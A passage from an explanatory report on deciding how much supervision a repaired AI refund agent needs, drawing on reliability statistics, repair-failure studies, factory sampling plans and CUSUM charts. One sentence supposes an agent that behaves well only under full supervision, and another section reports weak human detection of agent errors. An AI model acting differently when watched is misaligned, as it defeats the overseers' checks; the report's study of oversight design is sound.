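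The effect is smaller in Littlewood and colleagues' own example, where the old system's expected failure probability is about 1 in 1,000 and the assessor is certain that the new one is no worse. After 100,000 clean tests, reusing the old distribution gives an expected failure probability of about 1 in 112,000. The worst case that fits the assessor's beliefs is about 1 in 38,000, nearly three times as high.

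The same warning applies to the power prior, which also starts with a distribution from the old system. A low weight spreads that distribution out, which gives some protection but doesn't guarantee a cautious answer.

### The exchange rate between old and new cases

Small doubts about a change can mean that much more testing is needed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) considers a self-driving car whose maker wants to show, with 95% confidence, that it causes fatal accidents no more often than human drivers in the US. The assessor is initially 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than those drivers. On these assumptions, the first version must drive 69 million miles without a fatality.

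Suppose the old version completes the 69 million miles it needed when starting from zero, and the company then updates the software. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% confident of this, the new version needs about 19 million more miles. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, far more than the old version needed.

Zhao and colleagues explain that the comparison is uneven because the 69 million miles depended on a strong belief about the first version's safety, while the assessor has only the weaker belief that the new version is probably no worse. Direct evidence for the new version, such as fresh verification of its safety systems, may be worth more than the old mileage.

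A longer clean record for the old system can even lower confidence in the new one. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, found that confidence in the new system at first rose with the old system's clean record. In one set of examples, it peaked at between 460 and 530 million clean cases and then declined. The assessor had said only that the new system was probably no worse than the old one, so the old system could still be extraordinarily good and the new one not quite good enough. A longer clean record makes it more likely that the old system was extraordinarily good, which increases the doubt about the new one.

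Few assessors would believe this about a real repair, and Salako and colleagues don't expect them to. They take it as a sign that the assessor may have left something out. They distinguish a replacement system built by a better process from an old system with known defects removed. A better process usually produces better systems, but the old system might have been unusually good. When a defect is removed, the claim is that the new version is probably no worse than the old one, however good the old one was. They also warn against choosing whichever form of belief gives the most favourable answer.

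Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, call the stronger claim unconditional improvement and show that it removes the decline. More success by the old system now always helps, but only up to a ceiling. Suppose the assessor had some prior confidence that each version fails no more often than a strict target e, and the required limit is L. With an extremely long clean record for the old version and n clean cases for the new one, the assessor's confidence that the new version meets the limit is at least

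c(1 − e)^n / (c(1 − e)^n + (1 − c)(1 − L)^n)

Before any new testing, n is zero and the formula reduces to c. An assessor who is 90% confident in the repair can therefore be at most 90% confident in this guarantee, even after a billion clean cases from the old version. Only new cases can raise that confidence. The table applies the formula to a refund agent, with L at 1 in 1,000, e at 1 in 10,000 and a required confidence of 99%.

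| Confidence that the repair made the agent no worse | New clean cases needed |
|---:|---:|
| 50% | 5,103 |
| 80% | 3,564 |
| 90% | 2,663 |
| 95% | 1,834 |
| 99% | 0 |

At 50%, the agent needs more than the 4,602 cases a full restart requires. At 90%, it needs roughly as many as with a power-prior weight of 0.1.

These are best cases because they assume that the old version almost certainly met the stricter target. After one failure in 20,000 cases, an assessor with a uniform prior is only 59% confident of that. Unconditional improvement is easy to defend if the engineers add a separate check that can only block payments, because the new version's wrong payments will be a subset of the old version's. It is much harder to defend if they rewrite the agent's instructions, since that could change how the agent handles any request.

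In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) criticise the common practice of either reusing old evidence in full or discarding it. Their example is a self-driving car that has driven in a city through autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. They want to show that the car fails in no more than 1 in 1,000 scenarios. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of the winter driving and 9% of the summer driving, so they set their confidence that summer is no worse at 90%.

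With 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter record, the assessor's confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to about 89.9%, as much as about 120 extra summer scenarios would. At that point, roughly eight old winter scenarios count as much as one new summer scenario, but each additional winter scenario adds less than the one before, and the benefit levels off. A constant weight of 0.12 per winter scenario would give the same credit for the first 1,000 and far too much for the next 100,000.

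In this example, the driving conditions change but the car stays the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work, so their exchange rate can't simply be applied to a repaired agent. Weather records can show that summer has fewer difficult scenarios, but nobody has an equivalent record of what a rewritten instruction will do.

The existing methods also don't fully cover a demoted agent. Salako and Muhammad allow for failures in the record but assume the system has not changed significantly, while the methods for changed systems assume the old record contains no failures. Salako and colleagues note that engineers usually fix critical software after a failure and reassess it from scratch, and they say the case of an old version with failures still needs work. Until someone solves it, an assessor can use the published formulas to see how much depends on c,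 then look for evidence of how often repairs like this one go wrong.

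## How much does fixing the root cause prove?

Engineers can usually explain what went wrong and what they changed, and keeping credit after a repair depends on that explanation. If one badly worded instruction caused the $1,900 payment and the engineers have corrected it, the refund agent's 5,999 clean cases are evidence of how the agent works now. The original probation required fewer clean cases than that, so the agent could go back to work at once.

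The argument holds only if the engineers found the real cause, their repair removes it, the repair breaks nothing else, and the agent has no similar faults that its cases so far happened not to trigger. The engineers' explanation mostly concerns the first two conditions.

### Counting a repaired failure as a fraction

Weapons developers repair prototypes between rounds of testing, and they don't want to throw away the earlier results. They call the improvement from these repairs reliability growth. The US Department of Defense handbook *Reliability Growth Management* (2011) defines a fix effectiveness factor as the fraction by which a repair reduces the rate of one type of failure. With a factor of 0.8, a failure that used to happen ten times a year would happen twice. Hall (2008) worked on similar projections for systems that engineers test in separate trials, which is closer to the refund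 agent's situation.

An assessor can use the factor to adjust the record. ReliaWiki's *Crow Extended*, a page in an online reference for reliability engineers, describes a method that changes the number of observed failures in this way to estimate how reliable the repaired system will be. In the simplest version, a failure whose repair is 80% effective counts as 0.2 of a failure. With a uniform prior, the assessor's updated belief about p is then proportional to

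p^0.2 (1 − p)^(N − 0.2)

Reaching 99% confidence that p is below 1 in 1,000 now takes about 5,050 cases in total, compared with 6,635 if the failure counts in full.

| Effectiveness of the repair | The failure counts as | Total cases, limit rule | Total cases, prediction rule (46-case target) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 55% | 0.45 | about 5,570 | about 6,680 |
| 70% | 0.30 | about 5,260 | about 5,990 |
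| 80% | 0.20 | about 5,050 | about 5,530 |
| 85% | 0.15 | about 4,940 | about 5,300 |
| 100% | 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |

The handbook reports that fixes in past military programmes were 70% effective on average, with a range of 55% to 85%. These are averages for whole systems, and a footnote adds that software fixes may do better.

The refund agent has already handled 6,000 cases. Under the limit rule, it could return to work immediately if the repair were only a third effective. Under the prediction rule, the repair would need to be 70% effective, which is the historical average. Both calculations also count every clean case in full, so they still assume that the repair did no harm.

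### Letting new tests set the fraction

The effectiveness factor often comes from expert judgement, which ReliaWiki's *Failure Discounting* criticises as arbitrary and hard to agree on. The page describes an alternative from the statistician Lloyd that uses the test results since the repair. After n clean tests, the failure's value is the upper confidence limit on the chance that it will happen again:

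f = 1 − (1 − C)^(1/n)

At a confidence level C of 90%, the failure counts as 0.9 of a failure after one clean test, 0.684 after two and about 0.1 after 22. If the same cause produces another failure, the value goes back to 1.

The discount can be large. In ReliaWiki's example, 7 of 22 launches fail, from five different causes. By the last launch, those failures count as only 1.507 failures, so the system's estimated reliability is 93%, compared with 68% without discounting. Part of the difference arises because two of the causes each produced two failures, and the method counts each pair as one.

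This would work badly for the refund agent. After 22 clean refunds, the $1,900 payment would count as less than a tenth of a failure. But an agent that fails once in 1,000 cases has a 98% chance of completing 22 cases without a failure, even if the repair did nothing. Clean tests are evidence about a repair only if they include the situation that caused the failure.

Woods (1990), in *The Effect of Discounting Failures and Weighting Data*, tested discounting in simulations where he knew the true reliability. Each simulated system had five causes of failure and went through ten rounds of testing and repair, and he ran each scenario 500 times. Discounting failures after every clean test, or after every third, made the reliability estimates too high, especially in models that pool the results from all rounds. Requiring at least five clean tests between discounts greatly reduced the problem.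 But these systems failed often (reliability was about 64% in the sixth round of one scenario), so five clean tests would be far too few for a refund agent that rarely fails.

### What the National Academies panel objected to

A US National Research Council panel reviewed these methods in *Reliability Growth* (2015). It accepted growth models for planning how much testing a programme needs, and for tracking progress if their assumptions hold. It did not support using them to predict future reliability without comprehensive validation, which it expected would usually show that they can't predict far ahead.

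The panel also thought effectiveness factors were too subjective and uncertain for a calculated improvement to credibly prove that a repaired system complies when the original fell well short of its requirement. It suggested independent engineering analysis, tests aimed at the repair, or further tests of the whole system. It reported that simulation studies found Lloyd's discounting strongly optimistic, particularly when the true reliability was improving only modestly. A retailer using this method would therefore overestimate reliability most after a mediocre repair.

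In its *Reliability Growth* guidance, the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E) asks programmes to justify the effectiveness factors they assume. The retailer could ask its engineers to do the same, and have someone who didn't make the repair check their justification.

The Department of Defense warns that a correction made during testing may differ from the one in the final product, and that the final correction then needs its own test. If the retailer's engineers first add a temporary rule for partial returns and later rewrite the instructions, tests of the temporary rule don't show that the rewrite works.

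### One fault or many?

Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1997), in *Choosing a Testing Method to Deliver Reliability*, argue that "the fault" in a program is not a precise idea. Programmers define the fault by the change that cures it, but countless other changes would have cured the same failure. This is a problem for the phrase "root cause", which suggests that a program contains one identifiable fault that a repair either removes or doesn't. Frankl and colleagues instead define a fix by its results. The program must no longer fail on the inputs in question, and it must not fail on any input it handled correctly before.

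Two changes can fix the same failure but have different effects in other cases. The engineers could instruct the refund agent to pay only for the returned item, or add a check that blocks any payment above that item's price. Either might have prevented the $1,900 payment, but the check would also stop overpayments that happen for other reasons. Frankl and colleagues say it is often unrealistic to assume that a fix is perfect, especially in highly reliable programs, because the remaining failures may come from rare and complex patterns of behaviour.

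Even a perfect repair may change little. Suppose the refund agent has a single fault, which one case in 6,000 triggers. Removing it makes the agent perfect. Now suppose the agent has ten faults instead, each of which one case in 60,000 triggers. The overall failure probability is the same, but removing one fault only reduces it from 1 in 6,000 to about 1 in 6,700. Both agents are equally likely to fail once in 6,000 cases, so we can't tell from that record whether the repair removed the only fault or one of ten.

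A 1984 analysis in IBM's research journal modelled how often individual software defects cause problems for users. It found that most of the benefit of preventive repairs comes from fixing a small number of defects that cause frequent problems, and that users run into these early in the software's life. For most defects found after hundreds of months of use, it was better to send the repair only to users who had run into the problem, because repairs can introduce new errors. A fault that first appears on an agent's 6,000th case is probably one that rarely causes problems.

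The problem gets worse with repeated failures. If an agent fails ten times in 6,000 cases, each time from a new cause, and the engineers repair all ten perfectly, full credit makes its record look flawless. But new causes have been appearing about once every 600 cases, and another may appear soon. The Department of Defense counts the rate at which new types of failure appear among the factors that determine future reliability. The National Research Council warns that reliability estimates are too high if analysts ignore failure types that have not appeared yet.

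A fault can also hide other faults. *Probability Models for Sequential-Stage System Reliability Growth via Failure Mode Removal* (Gaver, Glazebrook and colleagues, 2000) models systems that work in stages, where a failure at one stage ends the test before the later stages run. The refund agent also works in stages, from verifying the customer to making the payment. If a fault made the old version reject many valid partial returns as ineligible, the payment step has processed few of them. Once the engineers repair the eligibility check, those requests will reach the payment step in large numbers, and the old record provides almost no evidence of how it will handle them. Gaver and colleagues assume that testers always remove the faults they find and never add new ones, and they warn that this probably makes their results optimistic.

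### How often repairs go wrong

In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2011) sampled fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a mature commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes were incorrect and had affected users. Fixes for concurrency bugs, which involve the timing of operations that run at once, were incorrect 39% of the time. The people making and reviewing the incorrect fixes often didn't know the code well. In 27% of these cases, the developer had never worked on the files before.

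An incorrect fix can leave the original fault in place, add a new one, or both. The difference matters to the retailer because a repair that does nothing leaves the old record valid. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 12% of security fixes in open-source software are incomplete or faulty. The research behind such figures found that about 7% of security fixes did not fully remove the vulnerability and nearly 5% harmed the software.

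If repairs to refund agents went equally well, the retailer could start with about 95% confidence that a repair had made the agent no worse. At 95% confidence in this no-worse-than belief, the agent would still have to complete at least 1,834 new clean cases, as calculated in the previous section. Treating all the incorrect fixes in Yin and colleagues' study as harmful would put the confidence nearer 80% and raise the requirement to at least 3,564 cases. Both confidence levels come from people repairing conventional code, and nobody has shown that rewriting an agent's instructions is as safe.

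A small risk of introducing a new fault can outweigh the benefit of removing a rare one. Suppose one case in 6,000 triggers the refund agent's fault and the repair is 80% effective. The repair then lowers the failure probability by 1 in 7,500. If it also has a 2% chance of introducing a fault that one case in 100 triggers, it raises the failure probability by 1 in 5,000 on average, which makes the agent worse overall.

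Liu and colleagues also studied 26 faulty or incomplete security fixes in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and found three main causes. Some developers treated the symptom rather than the cause. In one case, they removed a check that was crashing the system, which created a vulnerability that let the software release the same piece of memory twice. Others understood the flaw but missed other places where it occurred. One fix covered several file systems but left out another. In the remaining cases, developers understood the flaw but made a new mistake in the repair. One fix for a data leak cleared the wrong one of two variables with nearly identical names.

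Liu and colleagues found these cases by searching for words such as "incomplete" and "incorrect", so the collection shows how repairs fail but not how often. Most of the bad repairs came to light within 50 to 200 days, but the mistake with the two variables took 1,564 days. A busy retailer could complete 4,602 refunds in a few weeks, before customers have made many of the kinds of requests that come up over a year.

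### Repairs written by AI

Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, studied whether an AI coding agent that repeatedly tests and revises a program keeps a correct repair once it has found one. They gave a small language model 30 faulty Python functions and made it revise each one three times, even if the function was already correct. When the model had up-to-date test results, 82.0% of the programs were correct after one revision but only 67.3% after two. By then, the model had produced a correct version in 84.7% of the runs, but had replaced some of these with wrong ones.

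Gao and colleagues express the trade-off with two probabilities. Let a be the chance that a revision corrects a wrong program and b the chance that it breaks a correct one. Another revision is harmful on average if the chance that the program is already correct is above

a / (a + b)

If a is 40% and b is 10%, the threshold is 80%. If an engineer is 90% sure that a repair is correct, asking for one more revision would lower that chance to 85%.

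Outdated failure reports were especially harmful. In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues started from 27 correct programs and ran a somewhat larger model five times on each. With current test results, the model broke the program in 4 of 135 runs. With a failure report from an earlier, faulty version, it broke the program in 34. In one example, a repair had correctly changed a value from 12 to 4, but the model received a report from before the repair and changed the value back to 12.

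They then tried a safeguard that accepted a revision only after it passed further tests, and otherwise kept the last good version. It prevented all the observed damage to correct programs, but the model also repaired fewer of the faulty ones. In tests on 24 real bugs from nine software projects, neither the safeguards nor the kind of report had a statistically significant effect. The models in these experiments were far weaker than the coding agents companies now use, so the rates probably don't apply to those agents. But any agent that acts on a report about an old version can undo a good repair. The retailer should label every failure report with the configuration that produced it, and retest for the $1,900 error after every later change.

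### Evidence that would justify the credit

The engineers should first reproduce the failure with the old version. An agent built on a language model can respond differently to the same request, so a single clean replay proves little. Suppose the old version fails in 1 of 20 replays on average. If the repair changed nothing, 20 replays would still have a 36% chance of all being clean, and the engineers would need 59 to bring that chance below 5%. If they can't reproduce the failure at all, they can't show that they have removed it, and the retailer should count the failure in full.

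The next step is to look for faults of the same kind. Liu and colleagues advise developers to check similar functions, parallel parts of the system and other releases of the same software. Their program for comparing the patterns of past fixes found two unreported incomplete fixes when they ran it on 1,615 Linux vulnerabilities. For the refund agent, similar situations include exchanges, discounted bundles and orders that the customer partly cancelled before delivery. Another of the retailer's shops may also still use the old instructions.

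Such a search is useful, but its results don't belong in the count of clean cases. Frankl and colleagues distinguish tests designed to find failures from tests that reproduce ordinary use, and only the latter directly estimate how often the system will fail in practice. If the search finds several related faults, the engineers can repair them, but the retailer also has reason to expect more. The retailer has better reason to discount the original failure if a thorough search finds none.

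Finally, the engineers can rerun the old cases on the repaired agent. A similar rerun caught the faulty change to the lending software described earlier. If the refund agent's repair had introduced a fault that one case in 1,000 triggers, the agent would have only about a 0.25% chance of passing all 5,999 old cases. That assumes that the reviewers judged the original cases correctly and that the replays are realistic, which is difficult to achieve when a customer's next message depends on what the agent says.

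But a clean rerun can't replace probation, because engineers who repair every failure they see will end up with an agent that passes all its old cases, even if it still has many faults that those cases never triggered. The rerun is evidence that the repair did no harm, so it is a good reason to keep counting the earlier successes. If those count, the failure still counts in full, and the refund agent needs the further 635 or 3,229 clean cases calculated earlier, depending on the rule.

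Counting the failure as less than one also requires the other evidence from the replays and the search for similar faults. If that evidence supports treating the repair as 80% effective, the agent's 6,000 cases already satisfy both rules. Under the prediction rule, this would save the retailer about 108 hours of review at two minutes a case, which justifies using some of that time to check the repair.

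## How far down should a demoted system go, and how does it climb back?

When a retailer demotes its refund agent, it can resume reviewing every payment or only some, and it can return the agent's authority all at once or in stages. Factories have had written rules for similar decisions since the 1940s. A production-line inspector checks items much as the retailer's employee checks refunds, and checks fewer as good ones accumulate. When the inspector finds a defect, the rules set how much checking has to resume and for how long.

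### Check everything, then check a sample

Harold Dodge, one of the founders of statistical quality control, published his continuous sampling plan in 1943. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, reviews the plan and its many descendants. For the refund agent, it would work like this:

1. An employee checks every case until i cases in a row are clean.
2. The employee then checks only a fraction f of the cases, chosen at random.
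3. As soon as a checked case turns out to be a failure, the employee returns to step 1 and counts from zero.

Let p be the agent's failure probability and q = 1 − p. The average number of cases that pass during full checking is

u = (1 − q^i) / (p q^i)

During sampling, the employee finds a failure once in every 1/p checked cases. Since the employee checks only a fraction f, the average length of this phase is

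v = 1 / (f p)

Over the long run, the fraction of cases checked is

(u + f v) / (u + v)

The table shows the results when i is 1,000 and f is 5%. The last column assumes that the employee corrects every failure found.

| Failure probability | Average length of full checking | Average length of sampling | Cases checked | Failures that get through |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,052 | 200,000 | 5.5% | 1 in 10,600 cases |
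| 1 in 1,000 | 1,720 | 20,000 | 12.5% | 1 in 1,140 |
| 1 in 500 | 3,202 | 10,000 | 28% | 1 in 695 |
| 1 in 200 | 29,900 | 4,000 | 89% | 1 in 1,780 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.3 million | 2,000 | 99.9% | 1 in 122,000 |

Resetting the count therefore sets a bad agent back much more than a good one, even though nobody using the plan looks at the older record. A good agent soon completes another clean run, while an agent that fails once in 100 cases almost never does. The rate of uncaught failures is highest for a mediocre agent. When the failure probability is about 1 in 400, roughly 1 case in 660 is a failure that nobody catches.

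A factory can require only 1,000 clean items in a row because the inspector never stops checking. The retailer's original probation of 4,602 cases had to be longer because the agent worked unchecked afterwards. If the retailer kept that standard and also checked 5% of cases after probation, then over the long run it would check about 8% of cases for an agent that errs once in 10,000 cases, and 84% for one that errs once in 1,000.

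The right length of the clean run also depends on costs. Hryniewicz explains that if p is constant and costs are proportional to the number of cases, the cheapest policy is to check everything or nothing. At the earlier invented prices of $1 for a review and $1,900 for a wrong payment, the break-even point is a failure probability of 1 in 1,900. Sampling makes sense only because the retailer doesn't know whether the agent's failure probability is above or below that point, or because it may change from one to the other. A 1958 design by the statistician Francis Anscombe has the inspector check half of all items when quality is exactly at break-even. With f at 5%, the refund agent would then need a clean run of about 5,600 cases.

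### What the inspector has to notice

The plan depends on employees recognising failures. If employees caught only 13.6% of errors, as in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, an agent that fails once in 100 cases would look like one that fails once in 735. With the settings in the table, employees would check about 17% of its cases instead of 99.9%, and nearly 98% of its wrong payments would get through.

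Dodge also assumed that the inspector finds defects only by checking. The retailer hears about some wrong payments from customers, although a customer who received too much is less likely to complain. If the retailer learned of every failure, an agent that fails once in 1,000 cases would last 1,000 cases between demotions instead of 20,000, and employees would check 65% of its work. A retailer that copies a factory's clean run without allowing for complaints will therefore demote its agents much more often than a factory would.

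### Should one failure be enough?

Hryniewicz considers this immediate return to full checking the weakest point of Dodge's plan, because frequent switches are hard to organise. In 1951 Dodge and Mary Torrey proposed a more lenient version, CSP-2. After a failure, the employee keeps checking a sample and returns to full checking only if another failure turns up within the next k checked cases. Usually k equals i.

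With k and i both at 1,000, an agent that fails once in 10,000 cases goes about 2.3 million cases between demotions, compared with 200,000 under the original plan. Employees still check 99.8% of the cases handled by an agent that fails once in 100. The more lenient rule mainly benefits agents with failure rates between these two, and it raises the worst long-run rate of uncaught failures from about 1 in 660 cases to 1 in 515.

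A sudden deterioration is a bigger problem. At a 5% sampling rate, 19 failures get through on average for each one the employee finds. If the retailer waits for a second finding, about 38 get through. Dodge and Torrey's next version, CSP-3, therefore requires the inspector to check the next four items after a defect and return to full checking if any of them is defective. If a broken tool spoils half of all refunds, this check catches the problem 94% of the time. If the agent now fails once in 100 cases, the check catches it only 4% of the time.

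In 1975, Yuri Belyaev made Dodge's plan stricter for systems that fail during full checking. Suppose an agent needs 1,000 clean cases and fails on the 400th. Dodge's plan would require another 1,000. Belyaev's would add those 1,000 to the 600 the agent still had to complete, for a total of 1,600. A failure also lengthens the rest of the test under Littlewood and Wright's prediction rule.

The change adds little checking for a good agent. At a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, full checking lasts 1,111 cases on average instead of 1,052. But an agent that fails at least once in 1,000 cases will eventually stay under full checking for good, so it can't keep passing by luck as it could under a full restart.

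All these plans limit the average number of failures, which suits a retailer that can absorb an occasional $1,900 mistake but works badly for rare, catastrophic failures. An agent that causes a disaster once in 10,000 cases has a 90% chance of completing 1,000 clean ones, so a clean run is weak evidence that it is safe. Once sampling starts, 19 out of 20 disasters would happen in unchecked cases. For such failures, an organisation needs a barrier that works in every case, or direct evidence that the repair worked.

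### One level down or all the way?

Gerald Lieberman and Herbert Solomon introduced plans with several levels of sampling in 1955. The inspector checks fewer items at each higher level, moves up a level after a set number of clean checks, and drops one level after a defect. Two years later, Cyrus Derman, Sebastian Littauer and Solomon proposed stricter plans, including one in which the inspector returns to checking every item after any defect.

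Suppose the retailer has three levels above full checking, at which employees check 50%, 20% and 5% of cases. The system needs 1,000 clean checks to move up from each level.

| Failure probability | Cases checked if the agent drops one level | Cases checked if it drops to the bottom |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.4% | 6.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 27% | 40% |
| 1 in 500 | 78% | 82% |
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

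How far a demoted agent drops matters most for an agent of middling quality. It matters less when an agent at the top level suddenly gets much worse. If the agent starts failing once in 100 cases, 19 wrong payments get through on average before a check finds one. If it then drops one level at a time, about five more go uncaught on its way to the bottom, compared with none if it drops all the way at once. Most of the damage comes before the first demotion, so checking a larger share of cases at the top level would prevent more of it than a larger drop.

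Demoting an agent to the bottom level is expensive if the failure was a fluke. An agent that makes no more mistakes needs 8,000 cases to get from the bottom back to the top, and employees check 3,000 of them. If it drops only one level, they check 1,150 of the same 8,000. At $1 a review and $1,900 a wrong payment, dropping it to the bottom is worthwhile if there is more than about a one-in-six chance that its error rate has risen to 1 in 100.

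In 1972 Harold Sackrowitz proposed an inspection plan that combines a drop to the bottom with a quick return. After a defect, the inspector checks every item. If the first i items are all good, the process returns to one level above the one it fell from, unless it was already at the top. If any of them is defective, full checking continues until i items in a row are good, and the process then restarts at the lowest sampling level. When quality is constant, the long-run results are the same as under the stricter plan of Derman and his colleagues.

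In Sackrowitz's plan, a demoted system keeps credit for the level it had reached only if it passes its first test after the failure. If the test requires 1,000 consecutive cases without a failure (i = 1,000), an agent that fails once in 10,000 cases has a 90% chance of passing, one that fails once in 1,000 has a 37% chance, and one that fails once in 100 has almost none. The retailer could therefore keep the agent's earlier level on file without deciding beforehand how much weight to give it.

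### Different rules for going down and coming up

Manufacturers often accept or reject each batch of goods after inspecting a sample from it. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) is the current international standard for this. Its switching rules protect customers when quality falls and give producers a reason to keep quality high. The previous edition, ISO (1999), covered data, records and administrative procedures as well as physical goods, so the same approach could plausibly apply to a day's refunds.

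According to SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*, an inspector moves from normal to tightened inspection when two out of five or fewer consecutive batches fail. The inspector returns to normal inspection after accepting five batches in a row. If five batches fail during tightened inspection, the inspector stops accepting batches based on samples. A producer with a good enough score can qualify for reduced inspection, but one rejected batch returns the producer to normal inspection.

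A producer at the most lenient inspection level drops one level after a single bad batch. Moving it from normal to tightened inspection takes more evidence, and it then needs an unbroken run of accepted batches to return to normal. It must complete that run before its fifth rejection. If 90% of its batches pass tightened inspection, it has a 99% chance of doing so. If only half pass, the chance is about 15%.

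The US military standard *MIL-STD-1916* lets the government stop accepting a product after long periods of full checking. Acceptance can resume once the causes of the defects are gone or the contractor has taken other acceptable measures. Sampling then restarts at the tightened stage, and the producer returns to normal inspection only if its new batches qualify. For the refund agent, this would mean restoring some of its authority after a convincing repair and making the rest depend on how it handles new cases.

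### A more sensitive alarm after a repair

The retailer could also restore authority but make it easier to lose for a while. Many factories use cumulative-sum charts, or CUSUM charts, to detect small changes in a process. The operator records how far each measurement is above its target, subtracts an allowance, and adds the result to a running total. If y is the latest measurement's distance from the target in standard deviations, a common version is

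new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + y − 0.5)

The chart gives an alarm when the total exceeds 5. A second total detects measurements that are too low. After an alarm and an adjustment, the operator would normally restart both totals at zero.

James Lucas and Ronald Crosier suggested in 1982 that the operator restart them halfway to the alarm threshold, at 2.5. If the adjustment failed, the total has less far to go. If it worked, the total tends to fall back towards zero within a few measurements, and the chart then behaves as usual. The abstract of the paper's reprint, Lucas and Crosier (2000), in *Fast initial response for CUSUM quality-control schemes*, calls this head start especially valuable after an alarm. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the average number of measurements before an alarm:

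| How far the process is off target (standard deviations) | Restart at zero | Restart halfway |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 465 | 430 |
| 0.5 | 38.0 | 28.7 |
| 1 | 10.4 | 6.35 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

The head start catches a failed adjustment of one standard deviation 39% sooner, while false alarms come only 7.5% sooner. It also makes the chart slightly slower to detect changes that happen long after the restart, according to *A Numerical Approach to Performance Analysis of Quickest Change-Point Detection Procedures* (2009). The halfway point is only a convention. In *Optimal Design of the Shiryaev–Roberts Chart*, Polunchenko (2016) calculated the best starting value for a related chart by minimising the worst-case average delay, and found that a head start helps most when the deterioration is slight.

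Refunds are right or wrong, so the retailer would need a version that counts failures. In one simple design, each failure found adds 1 to a score and each clean checked case subtracts 1/2,500, but the score never goes below zero. The agent loses its authority when the score reaches 1.5, which normally takes two failures fairly close together. If the score starts at 0.75 after a repair, a single failure in the first 626 checked cases is enough.

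The chance of such an early failure is 99.8% for an agent that still fails once in 100 cases and about 6% for one that now fails once in 10,000. With 5% of cases checked, an average of about 38 wrong payments get through before the bad agent is demoted, and the head start reduces that to about 19. In effect, the retailer applies Dodge's strict rule just after the repair, when it has the most reason for doubt, and something like the lenient CSP-2 later.

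### When failures cluster or the system changes

The averages in Dodge's plan assume statistical control, which *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, by Derman, Johns and Lieberman, defines as a constant probability of a defect, with each item independent of the others. Refunds can break both conditions. If a faulty tool mishandles fifty refunds in a row, a 5% sample has about an 8% chance of missing all of them.

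One of the modified plans from that paper deals with clusters. The inspector divides production into short segments and checks one item from each. If that item is defective, the inspector also checks the rest of its segment before returning to full checking. An employee who finds one wrong refund could likewise check the 19 others from the same group of 20. This would show whether the failure was isolated, though it would not recover the money.

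Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan limits the average number of uncaught defects even when the process is not in statistical control, though with a different limit. In the worst case, every item is good during full inspection and bad during sampling. For the refund agent, with i at 1,000 and f at 5%, 19 failures would get through in every 1,020 cases, or about 1 in 54. That is twelve times the worst rate for an agent with a constant failure probability.

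Hryniewicz notes that critics consider these conditions hardly realistic because they amount to an "evil demon" trying to outwit the inspector. Factory machines don't detect when someone is checking, but a program that behaved well only under full supervision would come close to this worst case.

Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proposed a plan in 1945 that is less vulnerable to such changes. They divided production into large groups. Once the sample from a group contains too many defects, the inspector checks everything left in that group, then returns to sampling when the next one starts. With groups of 10,000 refunds, a 5% sample and no failures allowed, at most about 1 case in 526 would be an uncaught failure on average, however the failures were distributed. But the agent would regain its authority at the start of each group even if it was still failing constantly. Demotion for a fixed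 period limits the harm without showing that the agent has improved.

A clean run is also harder to interpret if the system changes during it. If engineers alter the refund agent's instructions after 600 of the required 1,000 cases, only 400 cases will come from the version that gets the authority. ISO intends its scheme for a series of batches from one producer using one production process, and requires separate treatment if there are several. To apply that condition, the retailer would have to decide which changes to the agent make it a new process.

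## When does a fix make it a different system?

The more a repair changes a system, the weaker the claim that the old record describes the repaired version. The retailer wants a change large enough to stop its agent from refunding whole orders for partial returns, but small enough that the 5,999 clean cases still count.

The agent only has to stay the same in whatever determines how often it makes a wrong payment. Engineers and regulators look for evidence of this in its configuration, the parts the repair left alone, its answers to old cases, and the people and methods that produced it. Any of these can support the belief that the repair made the agent no worse, but none is enough in every situation.

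### An identical configuration

The strictest test allows no change. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, list the conditions a clean run must meet to support a reliability claim. If the software changes during the run, the count starts again unless someone can justify keeping the earlier data. The claim covers only the version that ran, on the same hardware and with an identical pattern of use. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a chapter on evaluating software from its past use, rejects even a slight relaxation because software has many sharp choice points, so a small difference in use can produce a large difference in behavior.

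By this test every repaired system is new, including the refund agent. But even an unchanged program can start to fail. Daniels and Tudor describe one that counts its runs in a 16-bit number. It works 65,535 times, then fails on the next run, when the counter wraps round to zero. A program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run correctly for 35,040 hours, and fail the next day.

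Daniels and Tudor conclude that the chance of failure is rarely constant, and that most statistical claims about software are therefore unsound. That would also undermine the figure of 4,602. A constant chance of failure is more plausible for refunds, because different customers send a fairly random mix of requests. Still, the retailer should look for anything that builds up from one case to the next, such as notes the agent saves about customers.

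### Parts that the repair left alone

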